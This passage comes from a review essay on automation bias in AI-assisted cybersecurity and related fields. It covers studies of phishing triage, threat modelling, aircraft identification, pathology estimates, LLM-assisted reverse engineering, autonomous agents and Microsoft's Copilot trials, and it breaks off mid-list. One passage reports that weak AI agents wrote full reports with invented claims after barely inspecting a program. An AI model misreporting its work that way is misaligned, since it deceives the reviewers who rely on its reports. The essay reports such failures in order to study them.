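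The evidence of misplaced confidence is stronger, although it covers only GPT-4o. Mezzi and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigned to its own output. With good calibration, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this. The usual method sorts answers into groups by confidence, then calculates:

Calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × |share correct − average confidence|

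If a model gave 95% confidence to each of 100 answers and 67 were right, its calibration error would be 0.28, the same as GPT-4o's on exploited vulnerabilities. When the researchers added worked examples to the instructions, the model extracted vulnerabilities more accurately, but its calibration error rose to 0.35. Adding examples could therefore give a team better answers overall but make confidence a less reliable way to decide which ones to accept. Calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so these figures alone do not establish the overconfidence that Mezzi and colleagues describe.

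Readers of a finished report usually do not see these probabilities and have to rely on the wording. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model described the attack group WIRTE as "linked to Hamas and the Gaza Cybergang", while the experts' version had "believed to be linked". Without "believed to be", readers cannot tell from the sentence that the link is a judgement.

### What a reader can check

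Some errors are visible in the text, such as conflicting dates, conclusions with no source, and attributions that rest only on two names appearing together. Meng and colleagues suggest asking whether a conclusion would change if the date, region or victim's industry were different. If a report attributes an attack to a group only because that group often attacks banks in the region, the attribution is weak even if it is correct.

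Other checks need a public reference or evidence from the incident. The table shows all three kinds of check applied to examples from the studies.

| Claim or gap | Check from the text | Check with public references | Check with underlying evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT41 is based in Moscow | Look for a conflicting passage | Compare published profiles of the group | Examine the evidence that ties the group to a country |
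| A 40-character code identifies a malicious file | Check its length and characters | Search a malware database | Examine the file |
| Technique T1556.004 is "Bypass User Account Control" | Look for a description that does not fit | Look up the number in ATT&CK | Check the logs for the behaviour |
| Patching Exchange removed the attackers | Check the dates of the cited advisories | Read later advisories | Search the server for web shells |
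| The summary leaves out an exploited flaw | Usually impossible | Read the original report | Reconstruct the attack from logs |

The second row comes from an error that Chen and colleagues found. A model had presented a commit ID, the label for a saved change in a software project, as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. Both can be strings of 40 letters and digits, so even an expert cannot reliably tell them apart by appearance. An analyst who searched the network for that hash would waste time and might take the lack of matches as a sign that the network was clean.

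The number in the third row belongs to a different technique from the one named, tampering with authentication on network devices. A reader can correct the name from the catalogue, but would need evidence from the incident to tell whether the attacker used either technique.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models need outside databases to verify such details. Microsoft's system consults services such as VirusTotal, which collects information about malicious files, and then gives human experts a draft with citations. Databases can also contain planted information. Ranade and colleagues describe an earlier case in which someone uploaded altered samples to VirusTotal, and security products that relied on the service misclassified them.

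### Why secrecy limits experts

The people who hold the best evidence often cannot share it. A security company may have to protect a client's identity, and an intelligence agency may have to protect an informant or its access to an attacker's server. Attackers could also learn from published details which traces to remove. An outside expert then receives the conclusion without the logs, files or messages that support it.

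Expertise helps a reader judge whether a claim is plausible, but plausibility is a poor test of truth here, because a fabrication modelled on past reports will look familiar and a genuine report of a new method may look wrong. The professionals in Ranade and colleagues' experiment had neither sources nor a search engine, which made this harder.

Finding the same claim in several places may not confirm it, because three companies may all be repeating one confidential source. Meng and colleagues recommend removing near-duplicate reports and seeking support from different publishers. Removing near-duplicates catches copied text, but when publishers withhold their sources, an outsider cannot tell whether two differently worded reports rest on the same evidence.

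An organisation can search its own systems for the addresses and files that a report lists. A match is evidence to investigate, but it may not identify who was responsible, because attackers sometimes share tools and servers. Finding no match proves little, because the report may be false, or the attackers may have changed their tools or chosen other victims.

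## Who follows wrong advice among lay users, students and cadets

The professionals who judged fabricated threat reports in 2021 had nothing to check them against. In most of the experiments below, participants had the email, network record or picture in front of them, so a careful person could have caught many of the AI's mistakes. The most detailed evidence on whether training or experience helps comes from army cadets and pathologists, whose work differs from a security team's in important ways.

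### Phishing emails and network intrusions

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, asked non-experts to do two security tasks, both alone and with a language model. Some worked alone first, and others started with the model. Thirty-four people with backgrounds from computer science to administration sorted emails into phishing and genuine. Twenty-four people who were studying or researching cybersecurity looked for intrusions in records of network traffic. None of the 24 was a professional analyst or had done intrusion detection before. A few people did both tasks.

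Each person in the phishing task saw six emails, three of them phishing, and had AI help with three of the six. The assistant ran on Llama 2, a small model from 2023. The network task had four records, two of them attacks, and used GPT-4 as the assistant. In pilot tests, overly agreeable assistants had swayed people's decisions, so the researchers told both models to analyze independently and cite specific evidence.

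In the table, false alarms lower precision and missed attacks lower recall.

| Task | Who judged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Model alone | 60.0% | 100% |
| Phishing | Person alone | 72.7% | 91.2% |
| Phishing | Person with model | 76.6% | 94.2% |
| Network | Model alone | 100% | 50.0% |
| Network | Person alone | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| Network | Person with model | 78.3% | 75.0% |

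People did better with the model on both tasks, as novices did in vendor trials, but the improvement on phishing was small. The published percentages fit 35 false alarms on about 102 genuine emails without help (34%) and 15 on about 50 with help (30%), a difference that could easily be chance. The unaided figures cover twice as many emails as expected at three per person, so they may include first answers that people gave before consulting the model.

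On the network task, people missed 41% of attacks when working alone and 25% with GPT-4. There were only 24 attacks in the assisted part, so the gain was about four attacks. Everyone did the unaided part first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Tariq and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 helped because they had told it to treat every event as malicious unless the evidence convincingly showed otherwise. But GPT-4 on its own missed one of the two attacks. It may have helped more by analyzing the data than by giving verdicts, since only one participant simply asked it for a classification. The others asked it to examine features such as port numbers or to run a statistical test for anomalies.

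The phishing model also did better in conversation than alone. Its scores when used alone imply that it flagged five of the six emails, including two genuine ones. When people questioned it, 79% of its replies were correct, 12% were inconclusive and 9% were wrong. About 40% of the questions were about a specific part of the email, such as a link or the sender's address, and these may have produced more useful answers than requests for a verdict.

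### The effect of a confident tone

Tariq and colleagues classified each of the phishing model's replies as definite or hedged, and about half were definite. In a logistic regression, the odds that people followed the advice were 4.8 times as high when the wording was definite (coefficient 1.57, p = 0.026). If people followed hedged advice half the time, for example, they would follow definite advice 83% of the time.

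The researchers did not assign the tone at random. The model may have used definite wording mainly for obvious emails, about which people would have agreed with it anyway. Their further claim, that confident wording leads people into errors, rests on very few cases:

| What the person did | Phishing | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 14 | 14 |
| Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | 3 | 5 |
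| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 8 | 6 |

Advice corrected 28 answers and spoiled only eight, but wrong advice was rare. In the network task, about six of the 48 coded replies were incorrect, and people gave up a right answer after wrong advice five times. If each incorrect reply concerned a separate judgement, people gave way to nearly all of them. In the phishing task, about 12 of 138 replies were wrong, and people gave up three right answers. These counts leave out cases in which someone kept a right answer despite wrong advice, so they do not give a firm rate for either task. Still, the difference between the tasks is in the expected direction, because most people have read many emails but few have read raw network records.

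An experiment on tone would need to show everyone the same emails and verdicts, with definite wording for half the participants and hedged wording for the rest. The verdicts would have to be wrong often enough to count the errors.

### Routine tasks and hard ones

Pekaric (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, also found that a model's help could become harmful. In this exploratory focus-group study, one group made security decisions unaided and the other used a language model, on tasks ranging from simple to complex. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports that the group with the model was better at spotting phishing and ranking passwords by strength, rated security policies more consistently, and chose more targeted responses to incidents.

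On harder tasks, people with the model sometimes followed its incorrect suggestions, and their answers were less reliable. One such task was to match defences to advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time) or zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no patch yet).

People may check a model less when a task is hard, which could explain this result. Or they may check it just as much but get more wrong advice, since hard tasks are also hard for the model. In the second case, a better model would solve much of the problem. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by making the advice wrong equally often on easy and hard tasks.

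Pekaric reports a loss of "cognitive diversity" alongside the gain in consistency. Both could occur because people who consult the same model give more similar answers, whether the model is right or wrong. A security team that checks its work by comparing two analysts' answers would then learn less from their agreement.

*LLMs in Cybersecurity* also used the Brief Resilience Scale, a short questionnaire on how well people cope with stress. People with higher scores showed less automation bias and made better use of the model. Resilience is different from security knowledge, and people with high scores may have differed in other ways too, so the result is worth testing in a larger experiment but is a poor basis for choosing staff.

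### Judging whether a security threat is real

Companies often list possible threats to a system before they build it, and someone then has to decide which could really happen. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) designed an experiment on this task in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*. The paper is a registered report, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting the main data so they can't adjust the analysis to suit the results. They tested the design on 41 master's students, who first received four and a half hours of training.

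Each student judged 20 threats, half real and half bogus. Ten concerned an update to a code repository on GitHub, and ten concerned Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Mbaka and Tuma randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group could ask GPT-3.5 Turbo about each threat, one received a diagram of how data moves through the system, one had both, and one had neither.

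| Material | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Model and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The last column shows the number of correct decisions, which is the real threats accepted plus the bogus ones rejected. Students with only the model found two more real threats than students with nothing, but they also accepted 1.6 more bogus ones, so they made hardly any more correct decisions. Students with both the model and the diagram did little better than the 10 they would have scored by accepting all 20 threats. With about ten students in each group, a few unusual students could have produced that result.

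The model appears to have made students more willing to accept a threat as real, but not much better at telling real threats from bogus ones. That could still be useful if a missed threat would be very damaging and a false one takes up only an hour of someone's time. But the model would lengthen a team's list of threats, which is a problem if the team adopted it to shorten the list.

Mbaka and Tuma report that all 21 students with access to the model took the first advice it generated. This probably overstates how readily they accepted it, because the researchers recorded conversations only for threats that the student marked as real. If the model confirmed a bogus threat and the student rejected the advice, the records would omit the conversation. Nearly all the students were also new to security. Ten called themselves novices, nine had attended some lectures, and two had practical experience.

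The answer key is debatable in places, as it is for severity scores. In one threat, an attacker with no account submits code to a GitHub repository. The researchers count this as bogus because owners can set rules that protect parts of a repository. A student might reasonably ask whether the owner had set those rules, and a model's warning could be useful to an owner who had not.

Mbaka and Tuma designed the main experiment for practitioners recruited through platforms such as Upwork and Prolific, with questions on software and risk management to screen out people who exaggerate their skills. It drops the group that has only the diagram and compares participants who get no extra material, the model alone, or the model with the diagram. The experiment would test whether people with more knowledge question a first answer that students accepted. A newer model would make the test fairer, since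 GPT-3.5 Turbo was already dated by the time of the pilot.

### Cadets and the general public

Much larger samples are available from research outside security. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To make the groups similar, the study used only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

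Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. The main comparison uses the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

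| Easy trials with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to a right recommendation | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

These percentages are shares of all the trials, including those in which the AI was right. A logistic regression on only the trials with wrong advice gives more useful figures. After adjustment for age, sex, practice score, views on AI and knowledge of it, members of the public followed the wrong advice 18.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and cadets 8.3% of the time (4.4% to 12.1%). The coefficient for being a cadet was −0.94 with a standard error of 0.37, so a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times those of a similar member of the public, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.81.

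Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups rejected correct advice about equally is doubtful. It rests on the last row of the table, which they call algorithm aversion. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have produced about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easy trials with AI advice. The table has 516, which suggests that it includes trials in which the AI merely confirmed the cadet's first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

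The difference in following wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%, where chance would give 50%. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own guess to a recommendation, so following it is sensible. The cadets' advantage remained after the regression controlled for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

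West Point also teaches its students about AI, and the cadets scored higher than the public on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with it (0.41 against 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1). But the index did not predict who followed wrong advice once the regression controlled for other factors. Military training, the academy's selection of applicants or a stronger motive to do well could each explain the gap between the two groups. The public also took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT had made most people familiar with AI, while the cadets took it in 2025. An experiment that gave AI training to a randomly chosen half of a class would test far better whether the training protects anyone.

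The cadets paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of the rounds when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no clear difference to the cadets (6.5% against 6.1%), unlike the Dutch students, who rejected more of the advice attributed to an AI.

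Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign that cadets adjust their trust to the evidence. The habit is sensible, but it could not make anyone more accurate in the experiment, because an adviser with extensive testing was wrong as often as one without. A security analyst with the same habit would depend on whoever wrote the tool's description, often the vendor.

### Pathologists and the pull of a number

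Pathologists are closer to security analysts in one respect, since they make expert judgements every day that other experts dispute. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, 15 of whom had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working program that made its own mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

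One common type of genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of that line. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert crossed the line to agree with the AI. The change was correct in 29 of these and wrong in 38 (7% of the 560). The experts' average error still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. An aid can therefore make estimates more accurate on average and still cause more wrong decisions than it prevents at a decision threshold. The same could happen with CVSS if a tool brought analysts' scores nearer the official ones but moved more flaws into the wrong severity band.

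The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so experts must have deferred to it more often than that when it was wrong. But no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the pathologists' changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Regular CVSS users changed 43% of their severity ratings after nine months with no advice.

Many experts moved only part of the way towards the AI. Researchers call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has seen. A standard measure of it is:

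Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an expert's first estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40% and the expert's final estimate is 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. The AI's figure has moved the expert across the 25% line, even though the expert did not adopt it. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51. In a separate regression, the experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. With the countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

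Giving an adviser about half the weight is reasonable if the adviser is equally good and has worked independently. But the experts also moved towards the AI when its estimates were poor, although by less. They abandoned correct answers 19 times in 280 estimates both with and without the countdown, but the countdown made those errors larger. In these cases, their estimates were on average 27.8 points from the correct percentage under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. SOC analysts face similar pressure when the queue is long.

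More experienced experts relied less on the AI. The measure of reliance fell by 0.06 for each level on a four-level scale of experience, so someone with more than 15 years would score about 0.18 lower than someone with less than five. Only two participants had less than five years, so the estimate for that group is largely guesswork. The result also does not show how well experts chose when to rely on the AI, because someone who ignored good and bad advice alike would also score low.

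Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI somewhat less, while those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with AI assistance. A supervisor who sees a confident assessment would need to know whether the analyst was confident before or after seeing the AI's answer.

### Why realistic tasks may produce less bias

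Some experiments outside security find strong automation bias and others find none. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed AI systems that help people analyse data, and looked for differences between the studies that could explain the conflicting results. They count nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work.

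Of the studies that found automation bias, five used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant training but gave them unfamiliar work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups add up to ten studies, not nine.) Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had little reason to review the AI's recommendations properly, since crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly.

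This reading is plausible, so results from crowd workers may exaggerate how often professionals follow wrong advice. But the review counts studies without comparing the size of their effects, and the realistic studies differed in several ways at once, since their participants knew more, cared more about the result and had more familiar material. Many of the studies that found bias also asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to check than a diagnosis.

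The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Many security tools put users in a similar position. If an analyst can accept a proposed severity score with one click but must enter new values and write a justification to change it, a tired analyst has a reason to accept a score that looks slightly wrong. Making the score as easy to change as to accept would take little work and would remove that reason.

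### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to have people record their own answer before the tool shows its recommendation. For example, an analyst would choose CVSS values before seeing the tool's. The tool's values then can't anchor the analyst's first answer, and any disagreement shows which values to check again.

Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied more on an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming a view. In other studies they cite, people who formed a view first and then used the AI to test it relied on it more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that making people think slowly and deliberately can counter anchoring on the first suggestion, but that how well this works varies with the task, the users and the setting.

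People who answer before seeing advice can still follow it when it is wrong. Every participant in the aircraft experiment answered first, and members of the public still followed wrong advice about 18% of the time. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped. The pathologists had also made their own estimates, but two weeks before they saw the advice, so those estimates were no longer fresh in their minds.

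People can also start defending their first answer. In the experiment by Tariq and colleagues, people kept wrong answers despite correct advice 14 times. They gave up right answers for wrong advice less often. Deciding first may therefore lead people to keep some wrong answers as well as some right ones.

Deciding first can take a lot of time, because the user does the work that the tool was meant to save. At three minutes per flaw, the pace of the Italian scoring experiment, 100 flaws take five hours. Whether this is worth the time depends on how often the tool is wrong. In an invented example, deciding first lets an analyst catch an extra 30% of the tool's errors but also makes the analyst keep two wrong answers that the tool would have corrected. The analyst then ends up with fewer wrong answers only if the tool makes at least seven errors.

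| Invented example, 100 flaws | Tool wrong in 20 cases | Tool wrong in 5 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors caught | 6 | 1.5 |
| Good corrections refused | 2 | 2 |
| Net change in correct decisions | +4 | −0.5 |
| Extra time | 5 hours | 5 hours |

Each additional correct decision takes 75 minutes with the weaker tool, while with the better one the analyst spends five hours and does slightly worse. A team could save time by having analysts decide before seeing the tool's answer only where an error would be serious, such as for flaws in systems exposed to the internet. It could also ask them for just one judgement in advance, such as whether an attacker needs an account.

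A security team could also hide the AI's recommendation in a small random sample of cases. It would then learn how accurate its analysts are without the tool, and the analysts would get practice. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after their clinics introduced it. They also mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on an AI. A security team could run one by occasionally planting a wrong recommendation and seeing who notices, provided it corrects the record before anyone acts on it.

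Deciding first works much better for severity scores than for summaries. An analyst has to read a 3,000-word threat report to form an independent view of it, and then no longer needs the summary. Deciding first also doesn't help with alerts that a tool has filtered out, because the analyst never sees them. Someone has to check a sample of the discarded alerts instead.

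## Reverse engineers working with a language model

Reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, can take hours or days, while a person can judge a phishing email or a proposed severity score in a few minutes. An analyst may consult a language model dozens of times along the way, and a wrong answer early on can misdirect the rest of the work.

Programmers write source code with meaningful names and comments. A compiler turns it into processor instructions and discards most of the names and comments. Malware usually reaches analysts only in this compiled form, so they must reconstruct its logic to find out what it steals or which servers it contacts. Analysts also reverse engineer commercial software to find vulnerabilities, or to check what an attacker needs to exploit a known one. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Potential and Challenges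 of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* that the work demands knowledge of processors, compilers, operating systems and the tricks programmers use to hide what their code does.

Decompilers translate a program's instructions back into something like source code, but with placeholder names. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people use a language model inside a decompiler. Their conference slides show a function that appears only as "sub_2609", with several lines of arithmetic on variables such as "v4" and "v5". The model described it as decryption with TEA, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm. A novice could study that arithmetic for a long time without recognising the algorithm.

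### A survey and two invented programs

The researchers first surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About 43% were students, and 41% had more than three years of experience. A quarter found the models highly advantageous, 68% occasionally beneficial and 7% unhelpful. The most common use was to summarise a function (64%), while only 17% asked a model to find vulnerabilities.

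Forty-eight of these people then took part in an experiment. Half called themselves experts and half novices, with averages of six and two years of experience, so the novices were not complete beginners. Each person analysed two programs in random order, and the researchers switched the model on for one of them, chosen at random. In both programs, the task was to explain how an attacker could read a secret file:

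- RPC is a server that accepts commands over a network. The attacker has to log in as the administrator, whose password the program protects with a guessable key, and then send the right sequence of commands.
- Secrets is an encrypted file manager. The attacker can trick one of its commands into showing a file that belongs to the administrator, and use it to work out a weak encryption key.

Each program had 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code. Participants could read the code in IDA Pro, a widely used decompiler, but could not run it. They could choose among several models, with GPT-4o as the default, so the results come from assistants that were dated by late 2026.

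Two researchers scored each written solution from 0 to 8, with one point for each of seven facts and an eighth for a fully correct solution. They agreed on 753 of 768 points. The main measure combined the score with speed:

Understanding rate = score / solving time in minutes

A person who scores 4 in 50 minutes, for example, has a rate of 0.08 points per minute.

### Novices sped up and experts did not

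Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without the model and 0.07 with it (p = 0.03). Basque and colleagues put the gain at about 98%, using unrounded figures. The effect size was 0.38, apparently measured as Cliff's delta. If so, a randomly chosen assisted novice session would have a higher rate than an unassisted one about 69% of the time, ignoring ties.

Experts improved only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. They did use the model, sending it 728 queries compared with the novices' 789. It helped them get through standard algorithms such as TEA up to 2.4 times as fast. But with the model, they spent much longer on two functions with custom logic and returned to one of them up to 14 more times. They may have put the time they saved into the harder code, or the model's answers about that code may have confused them.

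Experience with language models made no clear difference to participants' understanding rates. Those who often used the models for reverse engineering were more cautious, sending about 20 queries per challenge compared with 35 for the others, but they did not get better results.

### Summaries, names and false vulnerabilities

The table covers 1,358 of the 1,517 queries. In the rest, people asked the model to identify known code or used a free chat.

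| Request to the model | Times used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a function | 625 | Higher understanding rate if the person then renamed the function or corrected its data types |
| Name a function | 328 | 85% of names right for standard algorithms, 57% for other functions |
| Name the variables | 287 | Higher understanding rate if the person then renamed the function |
| Explain a library function | 84 | Less useful than many participants thought |
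| Find vulnerabilities | 34 | Lower understanding scores |

The model named standard algorithms more accurately than people did, who got 66% right. The paper calls this difference significant but prints a p-value of 0.4, which may be a misprint. On the other 37 functions, which were custom, people were right 65% of the time and the model 57%, which is no clear difference. The model still misnamed more than four in ten of these, and custom functions matter most in malware that nobody has analysed before.

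With the model, experts finished with an average of 84 names, comments and data types in the decompiler, compared with 54 without it. Novices finished with 67, compared with 41. Those that people wrote themselves were associated with higher understanding scores, but those the model wrote were not. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces a person to commit to an idea of what the function does. Another possible explanation is that people who already understand a program find more things to name.

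The most successful users tended to question the model about a function when they first opened it and not ask about that function again. Eleven people worked this way throughout, and nine of them were among the ten with the highest success rates. This is weak evidence that the habit helps, because someone who understands a function at once has no reason to ask about it again.

### What the errors cost

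Twenty of the 96 written solutions contained a false statement about the program, ten from people with the model and ten from people without it. The model changed the kind of error more than the number. Three people using the model reported a buffer overflow (a memory error) in RPC that did not exist, which the model had suggested when they asked for vulnerabilities. They spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions concerned. A typical function took about two and a half minutes, so that increase would mean more than eight minutes. According to the slides by Basque and colleagues, all three submitted an incorrect solution early.

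The slides count these as three hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. This understates the error rate because it includes only hallucinations that someone believed until the end. One expert, for example, mentioned rejecting a memory error that the model had falsely reported. A more useful figure is three false leads from 34 requests for vulnerabilities, about 9%, although it also leaves out the errors that people caught.

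EURECOM, one of the institutes behind the study, published a plain-language summary called *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025). The summary reports that experts were among those most affected by false leads, but gives no separate figures for experts and novices. It also claims that the model misled people in about 20% of sessions. In the paper, 20% is the share of solutions that contained any false statement, and half of those solutions came from people who had no model.

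### Whether the gap closed

Basque and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between experts and novices with the model, and concluded that these novices reached expert rates. But a study with 24 people in each group could easily miss a real difference.

The individual rankings suggest that some novices narrowed the gap with experts while others remained far behind even with the model's help, a difference the average hides. When everyone had the model, the ten people with the highest rates were five novices and five experts, but the bottom ten were nine novices and one expert. If the groups had become equal, nine or more novices would be in the bottom ten by chance only about once in 200 tries.

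The scoring also favoured what the model does best, naming standard algorithms. Five of the 14 facts that earned points across the two programs were such names. On RPC, a novice who copied three of them from the assistant would earn three of the eight points without knowing how to attack the server.

Dividing the score by time makes this harder to see. An analyst who scores 2 in 20 minutes has a higher rate than one who scores 7 in 100 minutes (0.10 against 0.07 per minute), but has missed most of what the program does. That might be acceptable for deciding which of 50 suspicious files to examine first, but it would be dangerous for deciding whether malware has left a way back into the network. The scoring also penalizes false statements only through the time spent on them, which may be short if the analyst gives up early on a wrong theory.

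Basque and colleagues report average scores of 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, and describe these as results without the model. However, averaging all the sessions, including those with the model, gives the same figures. Without separate scores for sessions with and without the model, it is unknown whether the model helped novices understand more or just finish sooner.

The experiment also didn't test whether novices learned anything. As with the keyword-highlighting tool, that would require a later test without the assistant. One expert feared that novices would "reverse a lot of programs without actually understanding what's going on".

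Two programs are too few to show how much a model helps with reverse engineering in general, however many people analyse them. The model would look better on a program made mostly of standard algorithms and worse on one with mostly custom logic. Most participants (39 of 48) considered the two programs representative of real software, but neither contained obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling that malware authors often use. At work, an analyst could also run a program in a debugger and quickly see that a suspected overflow did not happen.

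### Agents on the same two programs

In October 2026, some of the same researchers compared the 48 people with AI agents that operated IDA Pro on their own (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026, *Humans vs. Machines*). They ran nine models five times on each program and scored them on the seven facts used earlier, leaving out the eighth point. The table gives average scores.

| Group or model | RPC (of 7) | Secrets (of 7) |
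|---|---|---|
| Ten people with the highest understanding rates | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten people with the lowest rates | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Other five models | 0.0 to 3.6 | 2.0 to 3.4 |

This time the researchers used a suitable test for the claim of equal performance, checking whether the data ruled out that an agent was more than one point worse than the best ten people. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed this test on both programs. They took about 11 minutes on each program, while the best people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

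The comparison has its own weaknesses. The programs' source code was public before some models finished training, so those models may have seen it. GPT-5.1 graded the agents' solutions, although it matched the consensus of three human graders on 94.5% of 200 sampled points. The ranking also appears to include people who had GPT-4o's help on the program in question, so "human" scores may partly reflect its work. That would make the agents' result more impressive, since they matched people who had some help.

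### Who should check whom

The usual practice of having a person review an agent's work makes less sense when the person is a novice and the agent is one of the best three. The middle 28 people scored more than two points below those agents on each program. If one of these people redid the analysis and disagreed with the agent, the agent would often be right, and the check would take about an hour. On small programs like these, having the agent look for what the novice missed would be more useful. Neither study tested this or had anyone review an agent's report.

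A weaker agent can write a convincing report after barely inspecting the program. Doria and colleagues found that in 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the agent had made at most two meaningful attempts to inspect the program but still wrote a full report, with invented claims. All 12 runs used open-weight models, which others can download and run. A reader might struggle to spot the invented claims in the report, but even a novice could see from the log how little the agent had inspected the program.

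People can also test individual claims instead of repeating the whole analysis. Zion Basque, who led the first study, describes his team doing this in *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, a July 2026 post on the site of Hex-Rays, which makes IDA Pro. At a qualifying round for the DEF CON hacking competition, his teammates suggested approaches and threw out attack code that did not work, but left the decompiler to their agents. One team's experience is weak evidence, but an attack is a good thing for a person to check because it either reads the secret file or fails.

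A claim that a program does nothing harmful is much harder to test, since the harmful part may run only on a certain date or network. An expert's time is better spent checking such claims, starting with which parts of the program the agent read. The three best agents covered about as much of the two small programs as the best people did, but larger programs may not fit into a model's working memory. In a sample of real software, Doria and colleagues found that the decompiled code of 39% of Windows application files and 2% of Linux system files was too long even for models that can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once.

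The agents also leave less for a reviewer to follow. On RPC, the best people typically spent 86% of their function visits returning to code they had already seen, compared with 8% for the best agents. People recorded what they learned as names and comments in the decompiler, but these agents never did, although they had the tools to. A team could require an agent to cite the function behind each claim so that a reviewer can read it.

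## Microsoft's randomized trials with novices and professionals

Between January 2024 and October 2025, Microsoft reported five trials of its own AI tools for security and IT staff, with about 800 participants in total. In the two earliest, an AI assistant raised novices' accuracy far more than professionals', much as a language model sped up novice reverse engineers but not experts. Only one trial included planted errors to test whether people would catch them. Analysts in that trial made more correct decisions with an AI agent than without it, but they missed almost half of the malicious emails the agent had labelled harmless.

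### Four tasks and two groups of analysts

Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, tested an early version of an assistant that Microsoft now sells as Security Copilot. Participants worked in Defender XDR, Microsoft's software for detecting and investigating intrusions. It contained two simulated attacks, one with ransomware and one in which criminals took over an email account to commit fraud. There were four tasks:

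- For the incident summary, participants wrote a short essay about what had happened. Those with Copilot could paste in its summary or rewrite it.
- For script analysis, they answered multiple-choice questions about scripts that the attackers had run.
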